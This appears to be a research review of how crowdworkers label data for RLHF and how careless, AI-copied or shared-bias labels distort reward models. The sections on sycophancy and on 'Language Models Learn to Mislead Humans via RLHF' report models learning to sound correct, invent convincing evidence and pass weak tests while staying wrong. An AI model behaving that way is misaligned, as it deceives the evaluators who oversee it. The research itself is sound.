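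| | Guesses | Copies a chatbot | Judges carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 50 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 5 hours |
| Left over on flat pay | $37.50 | $25.00 | −$25.00 |
| Left over with the bonus | $41.16 | $91.23 | $41.23 |

With the bonus, copying is worth more than twice as much as either guessing or careful work. Paying for accuracy can therefore reward annotators for using a chatbot. A flat rate with a strict reviewer has a similar effect, because copied work is likely to pass review. Copying is even more attractive for written answers, because guessing would mean writing random words, which a reviewer would immediately recognize as nonsense.

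This calculation leaves out the risk of losing the job, and the time saved may be smaller in practice. In a study by Veselovsky and colleagues, people who admitted using AI finished 22% faster, but AI users did not finish significantly faster where the researchers had made copying harder. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected AI users took longer, a median of about ten minutes compared with six for the others, although that difference could be due to chance. Some annotators may care more about avoiding mental effort than saving time. Neither study tested whether higher pay reduces AI use.

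### Why is it hard to detect?

A multiple-choice label looks the same whether a person or an AI chose it. Zhang and colleagues point out that most AI detectors need text, so they don't work on these labels. Their scoring rule is therefore designed to detect answers that resemble a model's.

Prolific offers researchers a check for suspicious behaviour, such as pasting, while people write. On its help page, Prolific advises against using the check in studies without free-text answers and warns that very short answers make detection harder. A newer Prolific check covers every type of question, but it looks for software pretending to be a participant. It probably wouldn't catch a person who reads a chatbot's answer on their phone and clicks the same one.

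When few annotators use AI, many of the answers flagged by even a good detector can be genuine. Prolific says its free-text check wrongly flagged 0.6% of genuine answers in its own tests. Suppose the check also catches 90% of AI answers, and 10 of 1,000 answers come from AI. It would flag nine of those and about six genuine ones, so two in five flagged answers would be genuine. If 300 of the 1,000 answers came from AI, it would flag 270 of them and only about four genuine ones.

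Researchers can look for signs of AI use in the answers themselves. When *A Penny for Your Prompts* asked "What's the shape of a red ball?", 41% of suspected AI users answered with more than one word, compared with 6% of the others. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the others. But two researchers who read all the responses accepted 11 people flagged by the pasting and self-report rules, and suspected six the rules had not flagged. Annotators can also learn to avoid answers that suggest AI use.

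Requesters who disable pasting to prevent AI use also lose one of the best signs of it. *A Penny for Your Prompts* disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, but at least 27.5% of people may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Asking people afterwards whether they used AI is an unreliable way to find out. Veselovsky and colleagues caught 31 people with their strictest rules, and only 11 of them admitted using it.

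### What do researchers notice?

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from AI. Among researchers with more than five years' crowdsourcing experience, the share was 60%.

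| What made researchers suspect AI | Number out of 44 |
|---|---|
| AI-like writing style | 28 |
| Unusually fast work | 28 |
| Overly fluent or generic answers | 19 |
| Very similar answers from several workers | 14 |
| Leftover formatting symbols | 14 |
| The worker volunteered it | 9 |
| An automated detector | 5 |

Formatting left over from a chatbot is fairly strong evidence that an annotator used AI, but whether an answer's style sounds like AI is a matter of opinion. Fast work is a good reason to doubt an answer whether or not AI produced it, but checking for speed misses annotators who take their time with a chatbot.

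Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected some AI use, and 31 of those had taken precautions. Twenty-one warned workers against using AI, 19 used attention checks, ten disabled copying and pasting, and six added CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out bots. The attention checks probably helped least, since language models can answer typical ones. The other ten researchers took no precautions, and half of them weren't sure what to do.

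Researchers also disagreed about what to do with suspicious answers. Twenty-five of the 44 excluded them, but six kept them without special treatment. Seventeen rejected workers' submissions, which is a harsh penalty if the only evidence is a generic writing style.

The survey shows that many researchers have encountered the problem, but it does not measure what share of answers comes from AI. Researchers who worry about AI use were probably more likely to respond, and others may have received AI answers without noticing. Nine respondents said they had used AI to help fill in the survey.

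### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

AI companies' own contractors also use AI. Scale AI's "Bulba" project had already received GPT-generated reasoning in 2023 and 2024. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) is based on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, who were anonymous because they weren't allowed to talk to the press. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but gave no number.

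One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what they said was their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had "just needed a little boost" and that the job had given them no joy or sense of contributing to society. This is one person's account, but it fits the idea that people use AI partly because the work is dull.

The internal rules show how hard enforcement is. One document forbids reviewers of contractors' work from using AI detection tools, which it describes as unreliable. Reviewers must instead judge "the overall pattern, not one clue", and must not tell contractors what raised suspicion. This secrecy makes detection harder to evade, but it also makes it harder for a wrongly accused contractor to appeal. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models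 to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

A fourth contractor, also anonymous, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either paid no attention and chose at random, or deliberately picked the worst response to sabotage the training. They weren't sure it made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. Nobody has verified this account, and it doesn't show how many people behave this way. If it is true, a ban on AI wouldn't stop it. Gold questions might catch someone who did this all the time, but would be less likely to catch someone who did it only on some items.

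### Correcting an AI's suggestions

Annotators who are allowed to use AI don't have to hide it, but they may still accept its suggestions without much thought. Beck and colleagues tested this with 2,784 people on Prolific. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure described as correct "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves so that they could control the mistakes.

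Beck and colleagues varied three things at random. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Some people who rejected a figure had to type in the correct one, while others did not. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. Beck and colleagues then measured accuracy on the other seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong.

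People who had to type in a correction rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall, they were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and time spent. The drop in rejected correct figures would have mattered more if the AI had made fewer mistakes.

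Neither the quality of the first three suggestions nor the bonus had a clear effect on accuracy. The bonus was small, and many people may have doubted they could reach the top 10%. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best on a difficult task.

Even 68% is not very good, since someone who rejected all seven suggestions without looking would have scored 57%. People caught 82% of figures with typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. The contractor with the warfarin question would have the same difficulty if an AI suggested the dangerous answer.

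People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than people who liked it, because they missed fewer of its mistakes. This isn't a reason to hire only sceptics, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which made distrust unusually useful. The sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions. The experiment had no group without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether they helped overall.

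### Suggestions for subjective labels

When a label has no clear right answer, an AI suggestion can change which label people choose without the change being clearly a mistake. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators. Most labelled quotes from group conversations in New York about health and COVID vaccination, choosing from 20 themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes. Some annotators saw no suggestions, and others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as text below the quote or as options that were already highlighted.

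| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with people's majority labels as the right answers | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Annotators who saw AI suggestions were no faster than those who didn't, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident and understood the basic task about as well, but their answers were much less varied and much closer to GPT-4's. This effect was strongest when the suggestions were already highlighted. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how helpful they found them.

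GPT-4's labels stayed the same, but its F1 score, which rewards a model for finding the right labels without adding wrong ones, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 because the people's answers changed. A company that built a benchmark this way would overestimate how well its model matches independent human judgement. Agreement between annotators would also rise, so the usual quality check would make the labels look better.

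The suggested labels may have been better than the ones people chose alone, since the annotators were crowdworkers on a difficult task and Schroeder and colleagues had no independent way to tell who was right. But GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (0.62) than either agreed with people who had seen no suggestions (0.47 and 0.44), which suggests that the two models interpreted the quotes similarly to each other and differently from people. This difference could change a study's conclusions. By majority vote, annotators without suggestions found that 4 of the 200 quotes showed someone basing a vaccine decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as text, that number rose to 19.

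### Can AI help make labels better?

AI help can make factual labels more accurate. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, individual people labeled 75.1% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, and the AI labeled 87.7% correctly. Accuracy was highest when the AI labeled the sentences where its confidence was high and a majority vote of people decided the other 280. It then reached 89.3%, or 91.3% if people could see the evidence the AI had found.

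Raters relied on the AI too much when it showed them its verdict and how confident it was. Search results and quotations helped them without causing this overreliance, at least at first. As the raters gained practice, even this evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

In newer results, people add less to the model's accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar division of work on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. Combining people's answers with those of GPT-5-mini gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On the questions where the model was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model scored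 37.7% by itself. Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions rather than catching wrong ones.

AI can also be better than crowdworkers at applying a researcher's definitions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers in the United States classified texts and agreed with human coders less than language models did. Annotators who secretly copy AI answers might therefore improve some datasets. Velutharambath and colleagues found that about half of the researchers who answered a question on acceptable uses would allow some AI help, such as with polishing grammar or factual tasks.

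Copying is still a problem for factual labels, because a majority vote helps only if annotators make different mistakes. If five people copy a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, their majority vote is also right 90% of the time, while the vote of five independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time would be right 94.2% of the time. Instead of paying five people for the chatbot's answer, the requester could have asked the chatbot directly for much less money and known where the label came from.

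Requesters hire people to compare responses about taking warfarin with ibuprofen because they want to know things like whether the warning is clear and whether the tone would put a patient off. They can ask a model whether the drugs are safe together. An annotator who passes on a chatbot's verdict provides no new evidence about clarity or tone, however accurate the chatbot is. An annotator who sees the chatbot's suggestion first may provide some, but the requester can't tell how much the suggestion influenced the answer without also asking people who haven't seen it.

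## What does a model learn from careless or uninformed labels?

A reward model learns from whatever labels it gets, including those from annotators who guessed, followed a shortcut or copied a chatbot. Random mistakes mostly make the reward model less confident. But if many annotators make the same mistake, the reward model learns it as a preference, and the language model trained on its scores will produce more of what the annotators wrongly liked.

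### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose careful judges prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, and annotators judge 60% of items carefully (an effort share θ of 0.6). The result depends on how they label the other 40%. The last column is the gap between the scores of A and B that the Bradley–Terry model would fit.

| Labels on the other 40% of items | Share choosing A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
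| Careful, like the rest | 80% | 1.39 |
| Coin tosses | 68% | 0.75 |
| Always the longer response, which is B | 48% | −0.08 |
| Always the longer response, which is A | 88% | 1.99 |

Labels chosen by coin toss cut the gap by almost half, but A still wins. Always picking the longer response can reverse the true order, but random guessing can't as long as some labels are careful, because it pulls every percentage towards 50 without crossing it.

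As with majority votes, collecting more labels reduces only the error from random labelling. If annotators favour length, a requester who collects a thousand labels just gets a more precise estimate of 48%.

Preferences are easiest to reverse when careful judges are almost evenly split. If careful judges choose A with probability *p*, and annotators judge a share θ of items carefully but use a shortcut that always picks B on the rest, the order reverses when θ*p* falls below one half. At *p* = 0.8, annotators would have to use the shortcut on more than 37.5% of items. At *p* = 0.55, about 9% is enough.

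Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that averaging doesn't remove a bias that pushes annotators' judgements in the same direction, even if each person judges independently. They suggest that long spells of distressing work might shift raters' preferences in this way, but they have not yet collected data to test it.

A shared gap in knowledge has the same effect, as when careful contractors who have never heard of warfarin mostly prefer the dangerous answer.

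### How much random error can a reward model take?

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) tested this by randomly flipping labels in four public preference datasets and training reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on them. The paper reports that performance held up until 30–40% of labels were wrong. As the coin-toss example would suggest, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% instead of reversing.

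A random guess between two options is wrong half the time, so flipping 30% of labels corresponds to guessing on 60% of items. By this measure, annotators could guess that often and their labels could still train a usable reward model.

This measure understates the damage, though. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. But if a model's best accuracy is 70%, a model that guessed at random would be right half the time and so still keep 71% of it. A model that keeps 90% has an accuracy of 63%, so it has lost about a third of its lead over guessing.

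The losses are also uneven. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports how RewardBench scores changed as random labels replaced a growing share of the training labels. RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, so 0.5 is roughly chance.

| Random labels | Overall | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.930 | 0.678 | 0.885 |
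| 50% | 0.757 | 0.894 | 0.636 | 0.878 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.872 | 0.548 | 0.743 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.542 | 0.441 | 0.480 |

When three-quarters of the labels were random, the model still did well on ordinary chat but was close to guessing on difficult comparisons. A requester who looked only at the overall score might not notice this weakness. Human labels are probably also most useful for difficult comparisons, since almost any judge can handle the easy ones.

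Random errors eventually harm the language model too. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a small model to summarise posts and hold conversations, using labels with a controlled share of mistakes. They measured its win rate, which is how often its answers beat those of the untrained version. Below 30% noise, a ten-point increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45% noise, training still improved the model overall.

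It is hard to say where real datasets fall on this curve. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used Anthropic dataset, are noisy, while another estimate is 10–15%. Nobody has a list of the correct labels, so such estimates often depend on disagreement, which is not the same as error because careful people also disagree on close calls.

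### A few hundred consistent labels

A reward model can learn a bad habit from far fewer labels if they all favour the same feature. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with about 71,600 comparisons from which they had removed responses containing lists or bold text. They then added pairs of responses that were identical except that the preferred one used a list. Without these pairs, the reward model favoured the version with a list 51% of the time. When they made up 0.7% of the data, or about 500 comparisons, it did so 77.5% of the time. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

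A preference for formatting was unusually easy to learn from these pairs, because the responses in each pair differed only in formatting and the rest of the data contained no counterexamples. In ordinary data, the response with bullet points would sometimes lose. But real annotators can favour formatting on far more than 0.7% of items, so the experiment doesn't necessarily exaggerate the danger.

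Unpaid users also tend to prefer longer, tidier answers. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of LMSYS Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Some of the longer answers were presumably better, but replacing contractors with users would not necessarily remove the bias.

### How training amplifies a shared preference

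A language model trained on a biased reward model can end up more biased than the people who labelled the data. In the usual form of RLHF, the training balances a higher reward against staying close to the original model. In the ideal case, for a long and a short response to the same prompt, the result is

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{long})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{short})} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{long})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{short})} \times e^{(r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}})/\beta}$$

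where β sets how strongly training penalises changes to the model. Suppose the two responses are equally good. Careful annotators split evenly, but the 40% of labels that follow the shortcut all go to the long one, so it wins 70% of the time and its score is 0.85 higher. If the original model was equally likely to give either response, then with β = 1 the trained model gives the long one 70% of the time. With β = 0.25, it gives the long one 97% of the time. A modest preference among annotators has become something the model almost always does.

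Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a similar process for flattery. If annotators tend to prefer answers that agree with what the user already believes, the reward model can learn to score agreement more highly. Training then increases agreement whenever the model's agreeing answers have a higher average reward than its other answers. They found that such reward gaps were common in their experiments, and they propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, which requires the developer to have identified the bias.

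General methods for cleaning up labels have trouble with errors that many annotators share. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin et al., 2024) treats bad labels as rare outliers. It proves that its method recovers the true reward if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset, for example from 100 in 10,000 labels to 1,000 in a million. If annotators use a shortcut on 40% of items, the number of bad labels grows in proportion to the dataset, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

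### Confident answers hide mistakes

Annotators can share an error even when they are paying attention. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*) asked one group of people on Prolific to rate AI answers for overall quality, and another group to mark specific errors. To check attention, they included some answers that belonged to a different question. Annotators rated these below the answer shown alongside more than 97% of the time, so very few were clicking at random.

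Refusing to answer lowered the quality ratings most. Factual errors and details that contradicted the user's request lowered them much less, so a single overall rating can fail to show that an answer is wrong. Annotators can see a refusal immediately but have to look things up to find a factual error.

Hosking and colleagues then had models answer in either a cautious or an authoritative style, without telling the annotators. The three researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. Annotators missed factual errors that the researchers found, and missed more of them when the answer sounded authoritative. Annotators also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

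Averaging can't remove this error because annotators share it. Answers that sounded more assertive also got higher quality ratings (correlation 0.68), though this could be partly because good answers tend to sound more confident. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to reward confidence.

The evidence that this happens is weaker. Llama 2, which Meta trained with a lot of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers were rated equally good. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways. The model that appeared most humble was made by Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked.

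### Annotators who don't notice a swapped choice

Annotators may have no settled preference to report at all. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* using a method called choice blindness. In the original version, psychologists asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had picked it. Most people didn't notice the swap.

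Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to compare 20 pairs of AI responses each. After some of the choices, Wu showed them one response on a new page, labeled as their choice, and asked why they had picked it. On four of the 20 trials, it was the response they had rejected. Participants did not report 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 never reported one.

One participant picked a response that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a muddled response that described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

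Wu concludes that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so the way a requester asks shapes the labels. That may well be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The swap came after the participant had chosen, when a real platform would already have recorded the label. Failing to notice the swap shows that people remember their choice poorly or aren't committed enough to it to object. It doesn't show that the choice was wrong, because someone can read two answers carefully, pick the better one, and forget it a few seconds later.

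The reasons people gave also suggest that many remembered something about their original choice. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the written reason fitted the response the participant had originally chosen. In 21%, it fitted the one swapped in, and in 35.5%, it was too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it". Only the remaining 9% counted as detections, because the participant had to say explicitly that the wrong response was on the page. Some people may have noticed the swap and chosen not to mention it.

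Testing whether labels are stable requires asking the same person the same question again, which Wu leaves for future work. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this with ten people after three days, and they often changed their minds about responses they had found only slightly better. Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs, which is barely above chance, but this doesn't show whether the old labels or the new ones were at fault.

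Replacing annotators with AI judges did not clearly solve the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen a response they had actually rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time. Most of these models are now at least a year old.

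### Losing the margin but keeping the order

Wu also trained two small reward models on HH-RLHF after flipping some of the labels. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, called the reward margin, halved when 16% of labels were wrong for one model and 33% for the other. Accuracy moved much less. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's preference changed |
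|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

At 10%, roughly 6% of the pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Training the same model twice from different random starting points would probably have produced some of these changes too.

Even a reward model that learned perfectly from noisy labels should show a smaller margin. Suppose careful judges prefer A 95% of the time, which gives a score gap of 2.94. If 16% of labels are flipped at random, A wins 80.6% of the time and the gap falls by more than half, to 1.42. Halving every score wouldn't change which response ranks highest. It would weaken the effect of RLHF on the model, but a developer could offset that by lowering β. Wu's result therefore fits Shen and colleagues' finding that random errors reduce a reward model's confidence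 before they reverse its choices.

The order of the scores also became less accurate, and Wu tested whether this matters in best-of-N selection, where a language model writes several answers and the reward model uses its scores to pick one. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and judged the quality of each pick with the reward model trained on the original labels. The more corrupted the labels, the less selection improved the answers, and at 50% corruption it was no better than picking at random.

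That endpoint was inevitable, because flipping half of the labels at random leaves no information in them. The losses at lower rates are more informative. But the judge was trained on the same dataset, including any mistakes already in it, so the test can't show whether users would have liked the answers less. Wu also warns that the corrupted models' top scores kept rising as the number of answers grew. This happens with any scoring system, since the best of 64 scores can't be lower than the best of the first eight.

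Random errors also made the smaller model's scores depend more on response length as the real signal weakened. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped.

### Are mistakes on close pairs worse?

The largest losses came when Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins. This nearly eliminated the signal and changed the smaller model's preference on 40% of test pairs. Flipping the 30% with the largest margins changed its preference on only 23%, about the same as flipping pairs at random.

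This seems to contradict Gao, Alon and Metzler, but the two experiments simulated different things. Gao, Alon and Metzler compared three kinds of error at the same overall rate, and the two that fell mostly on close pairs did no more damage than errors spread evenly. Their simulated annotators were unsure about close pairs and got some of them wrong. Wu reversed every pair in the group, whereas annotators who guess get only half of them wrong. Reversing every pair simulates annotators who all share the same wrong idea about close pairs.

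Even so, the size of Wu's effect is surprising. When a reward model trains on a pair, the strength of the correction is proportional to the probability the model gave to the response labeled worse. A reversed easy pair should therefore distort the scores more than a reversed close one. Wu suggests that the model learns mostly from close pairs. But the experiment used one dataset and two small models, and someone should repeat it before requesters rely on it.

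*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also found that the 20% of pairs with the lowest measured preference strength made a reward model worse, and that flipping labels identified as incorrect improved it. Flipping labels is risky when they share a strong bias, because a correct minority label can look like a mistake.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which.

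In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They earned $9 if they were certain and right, and $1 if they were certain and wrong. During an earlier training phase, Wen and colleagues removed people from both groups who were careless or agreed with the model too readily.

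For the passages, Wen and colleagues trained one version with a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments and another with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

| Task | Wrong verdicts, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
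| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, but evaluators approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were less accurate than random guessing.

The evaluators were making an effort. They used the full three minutes on the passages with both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which take around 15 minutes to read. The bonus paid people for being right without giving them time to check. A bonus wouldn't help the contractor who has two minutes for the warfarin question either. Everyone had the same bonus, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

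The models had become better at seeming correct. Their arguments contradicted themselves less and used more convincing invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read, but more of the faulty ones passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. This is unsurprising, because Wen and colleagues had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how the evaluators worked.

When they instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators much less. So the damage came mainly from what the reward measured rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

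### Was the experiment realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original study's code. During training, the code cut off each passage after a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

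They then repeated the training with the general reward, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while the original's had stayed near 50%.

The cut passages explain only part of the result. When Chandna and colleagues put them back but kept the other changes, the model learned almost nothing, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The new model or the new prompts must have made some difference, and the researchers didn't have the computing budget to find out which.

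Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately limited the information because real evaluators can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions this and presents the set-up as standard practice. The critics are right on that point, because a developer who found that the reward model couldn't see the text it was supposed to judge would normally fix it. We therefore can't use the figures to estimate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

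The experiment is still a useful example of what uninformed labels can do. A reward model without the passage is much like an annotator who has no time to read it, because both can rate the argument only on how convincing it sounds. If the reward measures only that, training does little to make the language model more accurate.

The programming result has held up better so far. The code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not rerun that training. They also did not repeat the human evaluations for either task, so it isn't known whether people would still approve more wrong answers from the corrected model.

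## How can one test whether labels reflect the judgement that was wanted?

Wen and colleagues could check whether their evaluators were right because every question had a correct answer. Most preference comparisons don't have one, so a requester who wants to test the labels first has to decide whose judgement they should match, and then collect some of those judgements for comparison.

### One answer, four right labels

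Suppose the patient on warfarin got answer B, the safe one, on a Saturday, when the pharmacy was shut and she had already taken two ibuprofen. Whether the answer was "good" depends on the target judgement (the verdicts here are invented):

| Target judgement | Question | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable fact | Is the claim about bleeding true? | Yes |
| The patient's own verdict, on Monday | Did the answer help you? | No, because she couldn't reach a pharmacist and didn't know what to do about the two tablets |
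| A pharmacist's verdict | Is the answer safe and complete? | Safe but incomplete, because it doesn't list signs of bleeding |
| The spread of views among patients | Would you find this answer helpful? | 60% yes, 40% no |

An annotator whose screen offers only "good" and "bad" has to guess which row the requester means.

A patient's judgement can't simply replace a pharmacist's. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that participants rated low-accuracy medical answers from AI about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. Those ratings are good evidence of what patients will believe, but they don't reliably show which answers are safe.

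### Which targets suit an accuracy bonus?

A bonus for accuracy is suitable when the requester wants a checkable fact and annotators have time to check it. It can also work when the requester wants the patient's or the pharmacist's judgement, if that person has recorded it, because the requester can then pay annotators for predicting it correctly.

When the requester wants to measure the spread of views, a bonus for matching the majority can distort the result, because it tempts annotators in the minority to hide their opinion, like the dissatisfied eBay buyer. If all of the 40% who did not find the answer helpful do this, the requester records that 100% of patients found it helpful.

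Economists use this kind of payment deliberately. *When in Rome* describes Krupka and Weber's method, in which people rate how appropriate an action is and earn money if their ratings match other people's. The method is meant to find the shared norm, so it doesn't matter if people set aside their private opinions.

The distortion may often be small. König-Kersting (2025), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, tested the method with more than 1,200 Mechanical Turk workers. Making the matching bonus more or less prominent didn't change the pattern of answers, and unpaid questions about personal beliefs produced similar answers when beliefs and norms were well aligned. But a requester who surveys a range of opinions is usually interested in cases where beliefs and norms differ.

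Agreement depends heavily on whether annotators give their own views or apply a rule, as Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues found in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups, which all labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.20 in the group that gave personal opinions and 0.78 in the group given detailed rules. It was 0.15 in the third group, which had only a short definition of hate speech, so a definition alone did not get people to apply the same standard.

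The 0.78 is good for a company that wants a consistent content policy, but it isn't evidence that the rules describe hate speech well. The 0.20 also isn't evidence that the first group was careless.

### How much does agreement prove?

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue that requesters should test labels as psychologists test questionnaires. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most interviewees calculated agreement and felt that others often wouldn't accept their labels without a high figure, though several said that high agreement doesn't imply correctness.

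Annotators can agree perfectly with each other even when 40% of their labels are wrong. Suppose two annotators label 100 answers as good or bad, and each matches the users' verdicts on 60. They agree on all 100 if they are wrong about the same 40 answers, but on only 20 if they are never wrong about the same answer.

Low agreement is more informative when each answer has a single target verdict. If two annotators label 100 answers and agree on only 60, at least one of them is wrong on each of the other 40. At most 160 of their 200 labels can then be right, an average accuracy of 80%. High agreement doesn't ensure high accuracy, because both annotators can make the same mistakes.

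Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, found a case where agreement and an expert's opinion gave different results. Three trained people and five language models labelled 2,560 messages from a teaching platform, using up to 72 codes such as "unit planning". The people's labels overlapped with one another's much more than with the models' (0.52 against 0.30, where 1 means identical sets of codes), so by the usual standard the models had done worse. An education researcher then compared pairs of labellings without knowing who had produced them. When the researcher had to choose between a person's labels and a model's, the person's were preferred only 51.5% of the time.

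On one code, about skills taught in English lessons, the human annotators agreed with one another about as well as usual (0.48). In the disputed cases, the expert endorsed the code 61% of the time when a model had applied it and 30% when a person had. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues think the annotators shared a habit of applying the code too narrowly. This is plausible, since the annotators had agreed on how to handle borderline cases during three rounds of practice. But there was only one expert, who might have interpreted the code unusually broadly, and half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed cases.

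### Asking the same person again

A label is a poor record of someone's judgement if that person would give a different label next week. Researchers seldom check this. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported repeat judgements by the same annotators. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees said of collecting repeat judgements, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

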